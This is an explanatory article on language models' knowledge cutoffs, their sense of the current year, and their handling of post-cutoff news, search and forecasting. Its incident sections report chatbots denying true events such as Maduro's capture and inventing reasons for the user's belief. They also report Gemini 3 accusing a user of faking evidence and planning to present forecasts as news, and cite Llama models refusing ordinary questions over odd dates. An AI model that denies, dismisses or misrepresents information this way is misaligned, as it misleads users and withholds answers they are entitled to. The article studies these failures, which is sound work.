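| Score | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (fully right) | 20 | 7.9% |
| 1 (partly right) | 27 | 10.7% |
| 0 (wrong or declined) | 205 | 81.4% |

At least 47 of these must have been attempts to answer, since a refusal scores zero. The researchers attribute the occasional full marks to lucky guesses or scoring errors. The PLLuM version therefore scored higher than the original on events absent from both models' training data, even though a user would have been safer with the original. This is a small example of the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

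The comparison involves only one pair of models, and the extra text may not be what made the PLLuM version less cautious. Judging by the version's technical name, its developers also trained it on people's preferences between answers. Even so, organisations that adapt an existing model to their own language or documents can't assume that the adapted model will decline post-cutoff questions as reliably as the original did, and should test it again.

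### Scheduled events that the benchmark excludes

The scheduled events that Pęzik and colleagues left out include Queen Elizabeth II's state funeral, the start of the Jewish New Year in 2022 and the London premiere of an *Avatar* film. They would probably also have left out the start date of the AI Act's high-risk rules if the EU had kept to it.

Models may behave quite differently when asked about scheduled events. A model has good reason to decline a question about who was shot outside a hotel in a month its training data doesn't cover, because nothing in that data suggests the answer. For a scheduled event, it has a specific date from a reliable source and only has to assume that the plan went ahead. GPT-4o's refusal rate on the benchmark was 99%. Its rate would probably be lower on questions about whether a scheduled rule has taken effect, but the benchmark doesn't show how much lower.

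The prompt also makes refusals more likely than in an ordinary conversation, since few users begin by telling an assistant not to speculate.

Researchers could build a better test from the roughly 6,700 rejected questions. Many are too easy or badly written, but researchers could select the ones about scheduled events, add questions about events whose schedules changed, and compare each model's refusal rate on this set with its rate on unpredictable news from the same months. If a model refused questions about scheduled events far less often, that would be direct evidence that knowing about a plan makes it more likely to project.

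### Results for newer models

The leaderboard has grown since the paper appeared, but in June 2026 its newest entry was a Mistral model from December 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than any on it. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 are older still, so their refusal rates come from an earlier generation of assistants.

Jia provides measured cutoffs for some models from 2026, based on their recall of market outcomes. The two methods can be compared on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which both give June 2024, seven months before the stated cutoff. That agreement makes it more likely that the gap is real. These are the results for newer models:

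| Model | Test | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | News | September 2024 | June and October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | News | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | News | August 2025 | August 2022 and January 2025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Market outcomes | August 2025 | September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | Market outcomes | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Market outcomes | January 2026 | October 2025 |

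Two dates in the last column mean the software found two changepoints. Most measured dates still come before the stated ones, by up to seven months in this table. A model's measured date can also vary by subject. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of news extended to September 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its recall of economic figures ended in mid-2021.

Models differ in how suddenly their knowledge stops. Gemini 3 Pro's average score on news fell from 1.57 for November 2024 to 0.14 for January 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's fell more gradually, from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09 for January, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March, and reached zero for June. Opus 4.5 usually couldn't correctly answer a question about an event in April 2025, even though that month is before its stated cutoff.

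The leaderboard's table gives no self-reported dates for these newer entries, and Jia's test doesn't involve asking models where their knowledge ends, so it is unclear whether recent models are better at naming their cutoff. The leaderboard's charts do show how often each model declined questions before and after its changepoints, but they cover no model released in 2026. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, uses Jia's estimate of December 2024 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B because its developer publishes no cutoff. Such estimates are uncertain. When Jia repeated the recall test on three models, with less randomness in their answers, one model's measured cutoff moved by four months.

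## How models represent the current year

When a question gives the date of an event, a model can compare it with its training cutoff. If the model's data ends in September 2024, for example, it has no record of how a vote in March 2025 turned out. But people usually ask who chairs an agency "now" or what the "latest" rule says, and whether the answer lies past the cutoff depends on when they ask. To recognize that its information may be out of date, the model then needs today's date as well. Training ends before release, so it can't teach the model the date of a later conversation, and the model has to guess the date unless someone supplies it.

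### Estimating the gap

OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-5* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). On 11 June 2026 it told customers that it would shut the model down on 11 December. Nobody outside the company could use GPT-5 in 2024, so if the model assumed the current year was its cutoff year, it would be wrong in every conversation with outside users.

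Suppose that people use the model evenly from its release until the notice in June 2026. The gap between cutoff and conversation then runs from about 10 months to about 20, and its average is

10 + ½ × (20 − 10) = 15 months

If no date is given, the model should assume that it is around January 2026 and that at least ten months have passed since its cutoff. It shouldn't be sure of the year, because 2025 and 2026 are almost equally likely.

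The assumed gap determines how safe a persistence answer looks. The last column below gives the chance that a fact is unchanged since the cutoff if it has a 5% chance of changing each month, or 0.95 to the power of the number of months:

| Assumed date | Gap | Chance that the fact is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 (the cutoff) | None | 100% |
| 7 August 2025 (release) | 10 months | 60% |
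| Early January 2026 (midpoint) | 15 months | 46% |
| 11 June 2026 (shutdown notice) | 20 months | 36% |
| 11 December 2026 (shutdown) | 26 months | 26% |

A model that assumes no time has passed since its training cutoff has no basis for warning users that a time-sensitive fact may be out of date. Fifteen months after the cutoff, that fact is more likely than not to have changed.

A model can't learn its release date or its time in service from its pretraining text, because developers collect that text before either is settled. It could learn typical release delays and service times from accounts of older models, but these may mislead it. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the midpoint of the first year in service comes only eight months after the cutoff. Even a model that correctly estimates the time between its cutoff and the current date will get the date wrong if it assumes too early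 a cutoff, as many of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested would.

### A year implied by verb tense

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a Stanford University study, measured models' idea of the present in two ways. The first relies on grammar. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there", or the same words with another year, and recorded the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" counted as past tense. "Is", "are" and "will" counted together as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events. The *associative year* is the first year y for which

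P(past verb after "In y there") < P(present or future verb after "In y there")

If past verbs lead by 0.60 to 0.35 for 2022 but trail by 0.40 to 0.55 for 2023, the associative year is 2023.

The researchers tested 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. On average, the associative year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years, or about ten months. These are five of the results, beside estimates from Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method:

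| Base model | End of training data | Associative year | Perplexity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |

The perplexity estimates were off by 2.71 years on average, but the comparison is slightly misleading because they date the Wikipedia text a model learned from rather than its newest training document. Verb tense is a better guide to when the training data ends.

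The associative year was earlier than the true year for eight of the 13 models, matched it for four, and was later only for OLMo2-7B. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, although it put OLMo2-7B's present in January 2029.

The associative year seems to reflect how people write about dates. OLMo 2 is a family of models with public training data. Its developers trained the models first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. Between the two stages, the smaller model's associative year moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024. When van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often past-tense and present-tense verbs followed "In [year] there" in the training text, the counts implied a move from 2020 to 2024.

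### The year a model names

The second measure is the *declarative year*, the year a model outputs when asked for the current year. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers.

Before post-training, the OLMo 2 models gave inconsistent answers about the current year. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. The first step of post-training was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model on example conversations. After this step, both models named 2023 every time they gave a year, with a probability between 50% and 60%. Their training data ended in 2023, which was also the most frequent year in the example conversations.

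To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on altered conversations. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently gave the year as 2021. When they instead added 200 to every year, it answered 2223. Fine-tuning therefore made the model's answer consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determined what that answer was.

The study treats a year close to the end of the training data as a good result, which makes sense for dating a model. That answer is less useful to someone talking to the model, because it amounts to assuming that no time has passed since the data ended. Developers could in principle use examples dated to the expected period of use, but the model would still give the same year for as long as it was in service.

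### Tracing the two years inside a model

van Adrichem and colleagues then looked for the parts of OLMo2-7B that produce each answer. A model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in this case, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers ran the model on "In [year], there" with two different years. They copied one small component of the activations, in effect a single number, from one run into the other and checked whether the verb took the tense that suited the copied year.

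The swap worked at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Swapping a randomly chosen component did nothing. In the early layers, the swap changed the tense even when the component came from a sum containing a number such as 1789, so the model was responding there to anything that looked like a year. The researchers compare looking up a tense for a year to recalling a fact, such as the capital of a country.

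A cruder test for the declarative year switched off parts of the network at one token and measured how much the answer changed. No consistent location emerged. The parts that mattered for "What is the current year?" differed from those for "Current year:", and the first word of the prompt often had the largest effect even when it was unrelated to time. In the same kind of test on verb tense, the tokens of the year mattered most.

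The researchers conclude that the two answers come from different mechanisms. The evidence is uneven, because they traced only one model in this way and did not try the more precise swap on the declarative year. Their attempts to change the two years provide stronger evidence.

### Attempts to change the year

They tried to move versions of OLMo2-1B to other years by three methods: stating the year in a system prompt, fine-tuning on conversations with shifted dates, and *weight editing*, which alters a small part of the network directly to change a chosen association. Here are the results for two of the target years:

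| Method | Declarative year, target 2005 | Associative year, target 2005 | Declarative year, target 2041 | Associative year, target 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2005 | 2020 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted dates | 2005 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Weight edit for the declarative year | 2005 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Weight edit for the associative year | 2023 | 1999 | 2023 | 2041 |

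The model given the system prompt in this table had seen a similar line, "The current year is 2023", during fine-tuning. It named the right year for 94.6% of the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, but its associative year matched the target for only 1.7%. Without that training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

The 1.7% success rate makes prompting look less effective than it is. It represents six target years, all between 2019 and 2030, because the associative year never left that range. The prompt therefore succeeded for six of the twelve targets in the range. When it gave the year as 2029, for instance, the associative year moved to 2029. Most of the failures involve targets such as 1920 or 2200, which no developer would give as today's date. In normal use, the date is only a year or two past the model's cutoff.

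Results for other families varied widely, and larger models were not consistently better. Qwen3.5-9B named every target year correctly, but its associative year matched the target only 1.1% of the time. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also named every year correctly and scored 53.3% on verb tense, the highest tense score in the study. Gemma 3 4B scored 40% on tense but only 23% on naming the year it had just been given.

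### From verb tense to facts

A model told that it is 2026 may therefore state the year correctly and still write about 2025 as if it were in the future. It might also treat events planned for 2025 as pending, and so give persistence answers despite having the correct date, but this is an inference. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not give models a date and then test them on events, and two of their other experiments suggest that the tense a model uses is only loosely connected to the facts it gives.

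In one, they asked about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics or the winner of the latest Nobel Peace Prize. They counted an answer as current if it was right for 2023, when the training data ended. These are the combined results for the two OLMo 2 models:

| Answer | Base models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 4% | 25% |
| Real but older | 81% | 16% |
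| Invented | 15% | 5% |
| Refused | 0% | 54% |

The base models' verb tenses placed the present in 2023 or 2024, but the facts they gave mostly came from earlier years. A model can evidently place the present near the end of its training data without giving the newest fact it learned. Outdated answers outnumbered invented ones by more than five to one. An answer counted as invented if it named something that never held the title, even if it didn't involve a made-up event. All the correct answers dated from before the cutoff, so the results concern how models choose among facts learned in training and don't cover questions about later events.

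The other experiment replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there". Those games take place in 2028, but the models favoured past verbs, and more strongly after fine-tuning. The wording may partly explain this preference, since sentences that begin with "During" usually describe something that has finished. The AI Act example involves the same mistake of treating a planned event as over.

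Some evidence also suggests that models compare a supplied date with their cutoff. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) varied the date line that software adds to the system prompts of six open models. Meta's Llama 3 models, whose prompts also state a cutoff of December 2023, often refused to answer ordinary questions when the date was absurd. One refusal included the phrase "the current year is 3846". Many of the smaller Llama model's refusals came with dates in 1941 and 1963, and changing the stated cutoff to a date before those years removed most of the loss in accuracy.

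Realistic dates had subtler effects. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed whether an answer was correct for a median of 6.6% of questions, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The questions covered subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the date should make no difference. It is still unknown whether a realistic date makes a model more careful about recent events. A model can also reject a correct date, as Gemini 3 did in a case the next section describes.

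### Aligning answers to a chosen year

In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues tried to make models use their newest facts. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. The researchers suspect this is because the training data contained less text about the most recent years.

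They tried three remedies. One was a prompt that added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question and gave a few examples. Another was fine-tuning on answers that were correct in 2022, without mentioning the year. In the third, *adaptive fine-tuning*, they found the latest year for which the model seemed to know each answer and trained it to name that year before answering. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct one:

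| Llama 2 70B | Score on 2022 answers | Score on the best-matching year, 2000–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the score on 2022 answers by 62%, while the score for matching any year barely changed. The model had become more likely to choose a recent fact from those it already had, and had learned few new ones. Further tests support this reading. The gain was no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions, and fine-tuning on answers from random years did not produce the gain.

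The adaptive method is also an early way to produce flagged answers. The model learns to begin with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", then give the year and the answer, so the user can tell how old the information may be. A wrong year would make an outdated answer more convincing, but the scores cover only the answers, so they don't show how often the year was right.

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, got similar results without retraining. Their method adds a date to the model's activations while it reads a question:

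1. Run a short text such as "2022" through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Multiply them by a number that sets the strength of the effect.
3. In one variant, do the same for the word "recent" and subtract part of the result.
4. Add the outcome to the activations for the user's question at the same layer, and let the model continue.

When asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the smallest Llama 2 model gave Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. When the activations for 2022 were added, it gave Fumio Kishida, who was prime minister that year. The largest Llama 2 model, scored against the 2022 answers to 9,000 of Zhao and colleagues' questions, got 13.0 with an ordinary prompt, 16.0 when the prompt included the year, and 19.1 with the added activations. A lighter form of fine-tuning than the one Zhao and colleagues used got 17.7. Preparing the activations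 takes a twentieth of a second, while the fine-tuning takes half an hour.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports mixed success with prompts that tell a model to ignore everything after an earlier date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) finds that prompts based on recall help most when the knowledge the model should ignore is only causally related to the question.

All these methods select from what a model has learned. Govindan and colleagues limit their claims to facts from before September 2022, because adding "2026" to Llama 2's activations can't supply the names of people who took office after its data ended. At best, the model would give the most recent answer it learned. It might also project an answer for the requested year, though none of these studies tests for that.

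Alignment may make such a projection more likely by making the model less willing to say it doesn't know. On 1,000 questions about 2022, the middle-sized Llama 2 model said "I don't know" 110 times with an ordinary prompt, 64 times when the prompt named the year and 94 times with the added activations. After fine-tuning, it said this only three times. Govindan and colleagues suspect overconfidence but did not investigate further. A developer who fine-tunes a model to give up-to-date answers would need to check that it still says so when it doesn't have one.

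## Two cases in which models rejected true news

A denial occurs when a model rejects a user's true report of a change. Denials drew public attention twice within seven weeks, first over what year it was and then over the capture of a head of state. Neither case involved a model inventing a development.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early and told it that the year was 2025. The model rejected this and repeatedly suggested that Karpathy was tricking it.

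Karpathy then showed the model articles and images from 2025. It called them fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It listed what it called "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written. When Karpathy supplied results from Google Image Search, the model pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that they were AI-generated too.

The model could not check any of this because Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once the tool was on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. It also apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

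Google's stated cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro is January 2025, so the model's knowledge was about ten months old. Karpathy suspected the test version had an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt gave an earlier date, the model had a specific reason to doubt the user, and the exchange is weaker evidence about the version Google released.

But users of the released version described similar problems. A newsletter writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction piece about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model's written reasoning treated that date as being in the future and the newsletter as fiction. The reasoning also expressed doubt that GPT-5, then three months old, was a real model. None of these doubts appeared in the edits it returned. This could matter because an editor who mistakes a news report for fiction has no reason to check its facts.

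### Real search results treated as fiction

Turning on search did not always remove the doubt. In February 2026, another user published excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on questions for which it had searched the web:

| Question | How the reasoning treated the search results |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | As a possible "alternate reality or satire", because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term |
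| Which language models are at the frontier? | As speculation about future models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 |
| What about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House? | As simulated material, probably part of a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | As part of a fictional setting or a request for predictions |

The model answered the first question correctly, naming Pete Hegseth, and the user said that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. In the third case, the prompt correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2026, but the model treated this as further evidence of a simulation.

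The reasoning on the fourth question comes closest to inventing developments. The model planned to "search and extrapolate", and to present a forecast as current news because it assumed the user wanted a forecast. If it had followed this plan, someone asking what had happened in 2026 would have received projections written as reports. The excerpts show only the plan, so they aren't evidence that the model gave such an answer.

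One user chose these examples because they were strange, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Google also shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Users have suggested that Google trained the model on so many tests that it came to treat anything unusual as a test, or that training it to resist malicious instructions in web pages made it distrust surprising content. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

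*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) reports similar wording in an older model's answers to questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025. In 79 cases the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, appeared to search but then answered that it didn't have enough information, and 31 of these answers gave a "future" or "fictional" date as the reason. The researchers suspect that their software failed to pass the search results on to the final answer, so this is weak evidence that the model was rejecting them.

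### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of the magazine Wired, asked several chatbots about it. "That didn't happen," ChatGPT replied. It blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action.

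Perplexity answered that "credible reporting or official records" did not support the premise of the question. It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims otherwise probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, was one of the people Barrett consulted about the errors. Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake.

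The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined the answers in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), which calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because of the phrase "as of late 2025". That is too generous, because the phrase applies only to Maduro's presidency and not to the statement that no invasion had taken place. If Perplexity's information ended in late 2025, it had no basis for denying an event in January.

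The reference to credible reporting makes the answer worse because it implies that Perplexity had checked the news and found no reports of the capture. Major news organisations had already covered it when Barrett asked. Both chatbots also invented a reason for the user's belief, which could lead someone to distrust the accurate report they had read.

Chatbots had made similar denials before. After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025, some chatbots denied the shooting and others named the wrong suspects, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025).

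### A dispute over the cause

Wired described the wrong answers about Maduro as "expected behavior" given the models' training cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a cutoff of September 2024. Marcus gave a similar explanation.

The Tow Center disagreed. On 5 January it asked ChatGPT Wired's question again, and this time the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search. It called the failure a product defect because companies advertise search as the way their chatbots stay current. In its view, telling users to expect such errors makes them responsible for a decision they cannot see or control.

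The retest shows that the cutoff alone can't explain the error, but it doesn't show why ChatGPT failed to search the first time. In the two days between the tests, many reports of the capture appeared online, and OpenAI may have changed its product. Marcus got a correct answer only a couple of hours after reading of Barrett's test and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem, but he offered no evidence. ChatGPT can also search on one occasion and not on another when asked the same question. To separate these explanations, someone would have had to ask the question many times on 3 January and record whether ChatGPT searched each time.

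A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the flag meant that the system used less computing power on the question and could fall back on outdated data. If the system flagged the question because the claim sounded unlikely, it put less effort into checking a claim that especially needed it.

ChatGPT didn't know the news because of its training cutoff, and it didn't find out because it didn't search. Neither fact explains why it denied the news, since it could have abstained even without a search. GPT-4o nearly always abstained in LLMLagBench when told not to speculate.

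### Deciding when to search

Chatbots don't search for every question because searching costs money and delays the answer. Whether they search depends partly on the company's instructions and partly on the model. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

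Many of those prompts needed no recent information, so a low rate isn't necessarily a fault. In the researchers' ratings, searching made GPT-5.3-chat's answers more factually accurate but Claude Sonnet 4.6's slightly less so.

The researchers also swapped system prompts between OpenAI models, using copies that other people had extracted and published. With its own instructions, o4-mini ran searches in response to 634 prompts, compared with 478 when it had GPT-5.3-chat's instructions. GPT-5.3-chat did so for 140 prompts with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. The instructions therefore affected how often a model searched, but less than the model's own tendencies did.

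To measure missed searches, researchers need questions that a model can't answer from memory. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, a study with tests from August 2026, used 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models could search up to twice. For comparison, Kale also ran a separate system that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results:

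| Model | Questions searched | Correct, when the model decided | Correct, when the system always searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66% | 88% |

When the models didn't search, they got every question wrong. Each question had an answer that used to be correct, so many of these errors were probably persistence answers, but Kale did not classify them. Missed searches account for only part of the gap between the last two columns, because the separate system also used a different search engine and wrote its queries differently.

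Kale had two reviewers examine a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. Most came from a badly worded query or from poor or outdated sources. In 7% to 16% of cases, depending on the model, the search had found the right information but the answer didn't reflect it. This was the smallest group for all four models tested. It would include cases where a model rejected good evidence, as Gemini 3 was inclined to do, though Kale did not test Gemini.

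The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98–99% of news questions that contained a cue such as "recent" or a year, but only 77–82% of those without one. For Mistral Small, the rates were 34% and 2%. A person asking about that morning's news may see no need to mention the date. The researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting their results, and questions with and without cues may differ in other ways.

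A model can also indicate that it lacks information without searching for it. Mistral Small had a search tool but did not use it for 152 of the news questions, and for 90 of those it chose the option "not enough information". That answer is safer than a denial but less useful than looking up the news.

### How an old assumption defeats new evidence

Someone who hears a surprising report should weigh how unlikely the event seemed beforehand against how strongly the report supports it. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, expresses this in odds:

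odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the event happened) ÷ P(report if it did not)

Suppose a user's report of Maduro's capture is 50 times as likely if the capture happened as if it didn't. A model that assumes almost nothing has changed since its cutoff might give the capture a starting probability of 1 in 10,000. The report raises this to only about 0.5%, so a denial seems reasonable. Language models don't necessarily run this calculation, but it shows where their reasoning can go wrong.

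A model that allowed for fifteen months of unknown events might start at 2%, and the same report would then raise the probability to about 50%. The model should then search. But a model that is almost certain Maduro is in office has little reason to check, so it may not search at all.

More evidence should overcome even a very low starting probability. Three independent reports of the same strength multiply the odds by 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000, which raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 93%. But if one person forged all three, they provide little more evidence than one report, and the probability stays near 0.5%.

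Gemini 3 treated Karpathy's evidence in this second way. It attributed every article and image to the same prankster, so it had a reason to discount each new item too. Search results changed its conclusion, probably because Karpathy had no control over them. In the February excerpts, the model suspected that it was in a simulation or a test. Whoever runs a test can also fake the search results and the date, so evidence supplied within the conversation can't easily disprove that suspicion.

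A model also has to consider whether its training data would include a record of an event if it had happened. If someone claims that the United States captured Maduro in 2022, a model trained to September 2024 can fairly reject the claim, because its training data would contain thousands of reports of such an event. For a capture in January 2026, the training data would contain no reports whether or not it happened. The two probabilities in the formula are then equal, so the absence of a record leaves the odds unchanged, and ChatGPT had no basis for denying the capture.

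### When doubt is justified

Some scepticism about the Maduro story was justified. Photographs spread online that appeared to show Maduro under armed guard at an airfield, and EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that Google's AI tools had created some of them. PolitiFact found signs of AI in images and videos of people supposedly celebrating in Venezuela. A chatbot that correctly identified one of these pictures as fake would still have been wrong to conclude that the capture had not taken place.

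Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of accepting false news. In August 2025, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, by the news-site rating company NewsGuard, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time. NewsGuard says the chatbots no longer cited their cutoffs or declined to answer, and instead drew on unreliable web pages. A year later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online.

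Search can therefore lead a model to wrongly confirm a claim instead of wrongly denying one. However, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment run with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign governments. Training a model to accept whatever users told it about recent events would remove that protection.

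Making a model more suspicious in general can backfire. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, asked models to play various US adults and rate true and false claims about events after October 2023 on a scale from 1 to 7. Some instructions described the persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. Others also included a reminder that using such a tactic doesn't make a claim false.

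The description of tactics alone halved the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash's average ratings of true and false claims, from 0.88 points to 0.44, because the model's belief in true claims fell while its belief in false ones did not. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96 points. These figures cover claims on which the model reported having no factual basis for a judgement. GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder, so the harm from teaching doubt alone depends on the model. AI wrote all the false claims in the experiment, so the results may not apply to rumours made up by people.

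*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes two related errors in models that judge videos. A model without outside evidence was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events, and in one case it treated 29 February 2024 as a date that didn't exist. A model with access to evidence took a lack of supporting reports as proof that a claim was false.

A failed search is stronger evidence against a report when the event would have received more coverage. If a report said that the United States had captured a president the day before, and a working search of major news outlets found no mention of it, the report would almost certainly be false. The same empty result would be much weaker evidence in the first minutes after the reported capture. An empty search for the Solvents Safety Board's final rule might be weak evidence even after a month, because few journalists cover exposure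 limits for solvents.

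## Forecasts that are labelled and scored

If a search finds no trace of the Solvents Safety Board's final rule, a model can still estimate how likely it is that the board has issued one. The model would use the same reasoning that might lead it to invent a publication date. That reasoning is often sound, and the best AI systems now make such estimates about as well as professional forecasters. If the model says "There is an 80% chance that the board has finalised the rule", the user learns what it inferred and how much to trust the inference.

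### The cost of claiming certainty

Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose that there really is a 0.8 chance that the board has finalised its rule:

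| Stated probability | Score if the rule exists | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 |
| 1 (a flat "yes") | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

If the true chance is p, the average score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for misstating that uncertainty, and for a flat "yes" it is 0.2², or 0.04. The penalty for stating a story as fact grows as a model adds detail. The longer solvent story, in which the rule also survives in court and takes effect on time, has a 0.512 chance of being true. A forecast of 0.512 would score 0.25 on average, while stating the story as fact would score 0.49.

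A single question rarely exposes overconfidence. The rule exists four times out of five, and in those cases the flat "yes" scores 0 and the honest forecast scores 0.04, where lower is better. The honest forecaster scores better only over many questions. Counting right answers would never show the difference, because both forecasters favour "yes" and are right 80% of the time.

### Contests against professional forecasters

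Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a series of contests for forecasting bots, with $175,000 a year in prizes. Professional forecasters also answer some of the questions. One question from spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome, divided by the professionals' probability. The last column below converts each season's average into an example in which the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%:

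| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The near tie applies only to the best systems. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

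Contest bots can usually search. In the spring season, the organisers gave their own bots today's date, background on the question and a summary of recent news. They prompted the model to write down what would happen if nothing changed, describe one way the answer could turn out to be "no" and one way it could be "yes", and then give a probability. The model therefore had to compare the outcome if nothing changed with a projected development and judge how likely each was.

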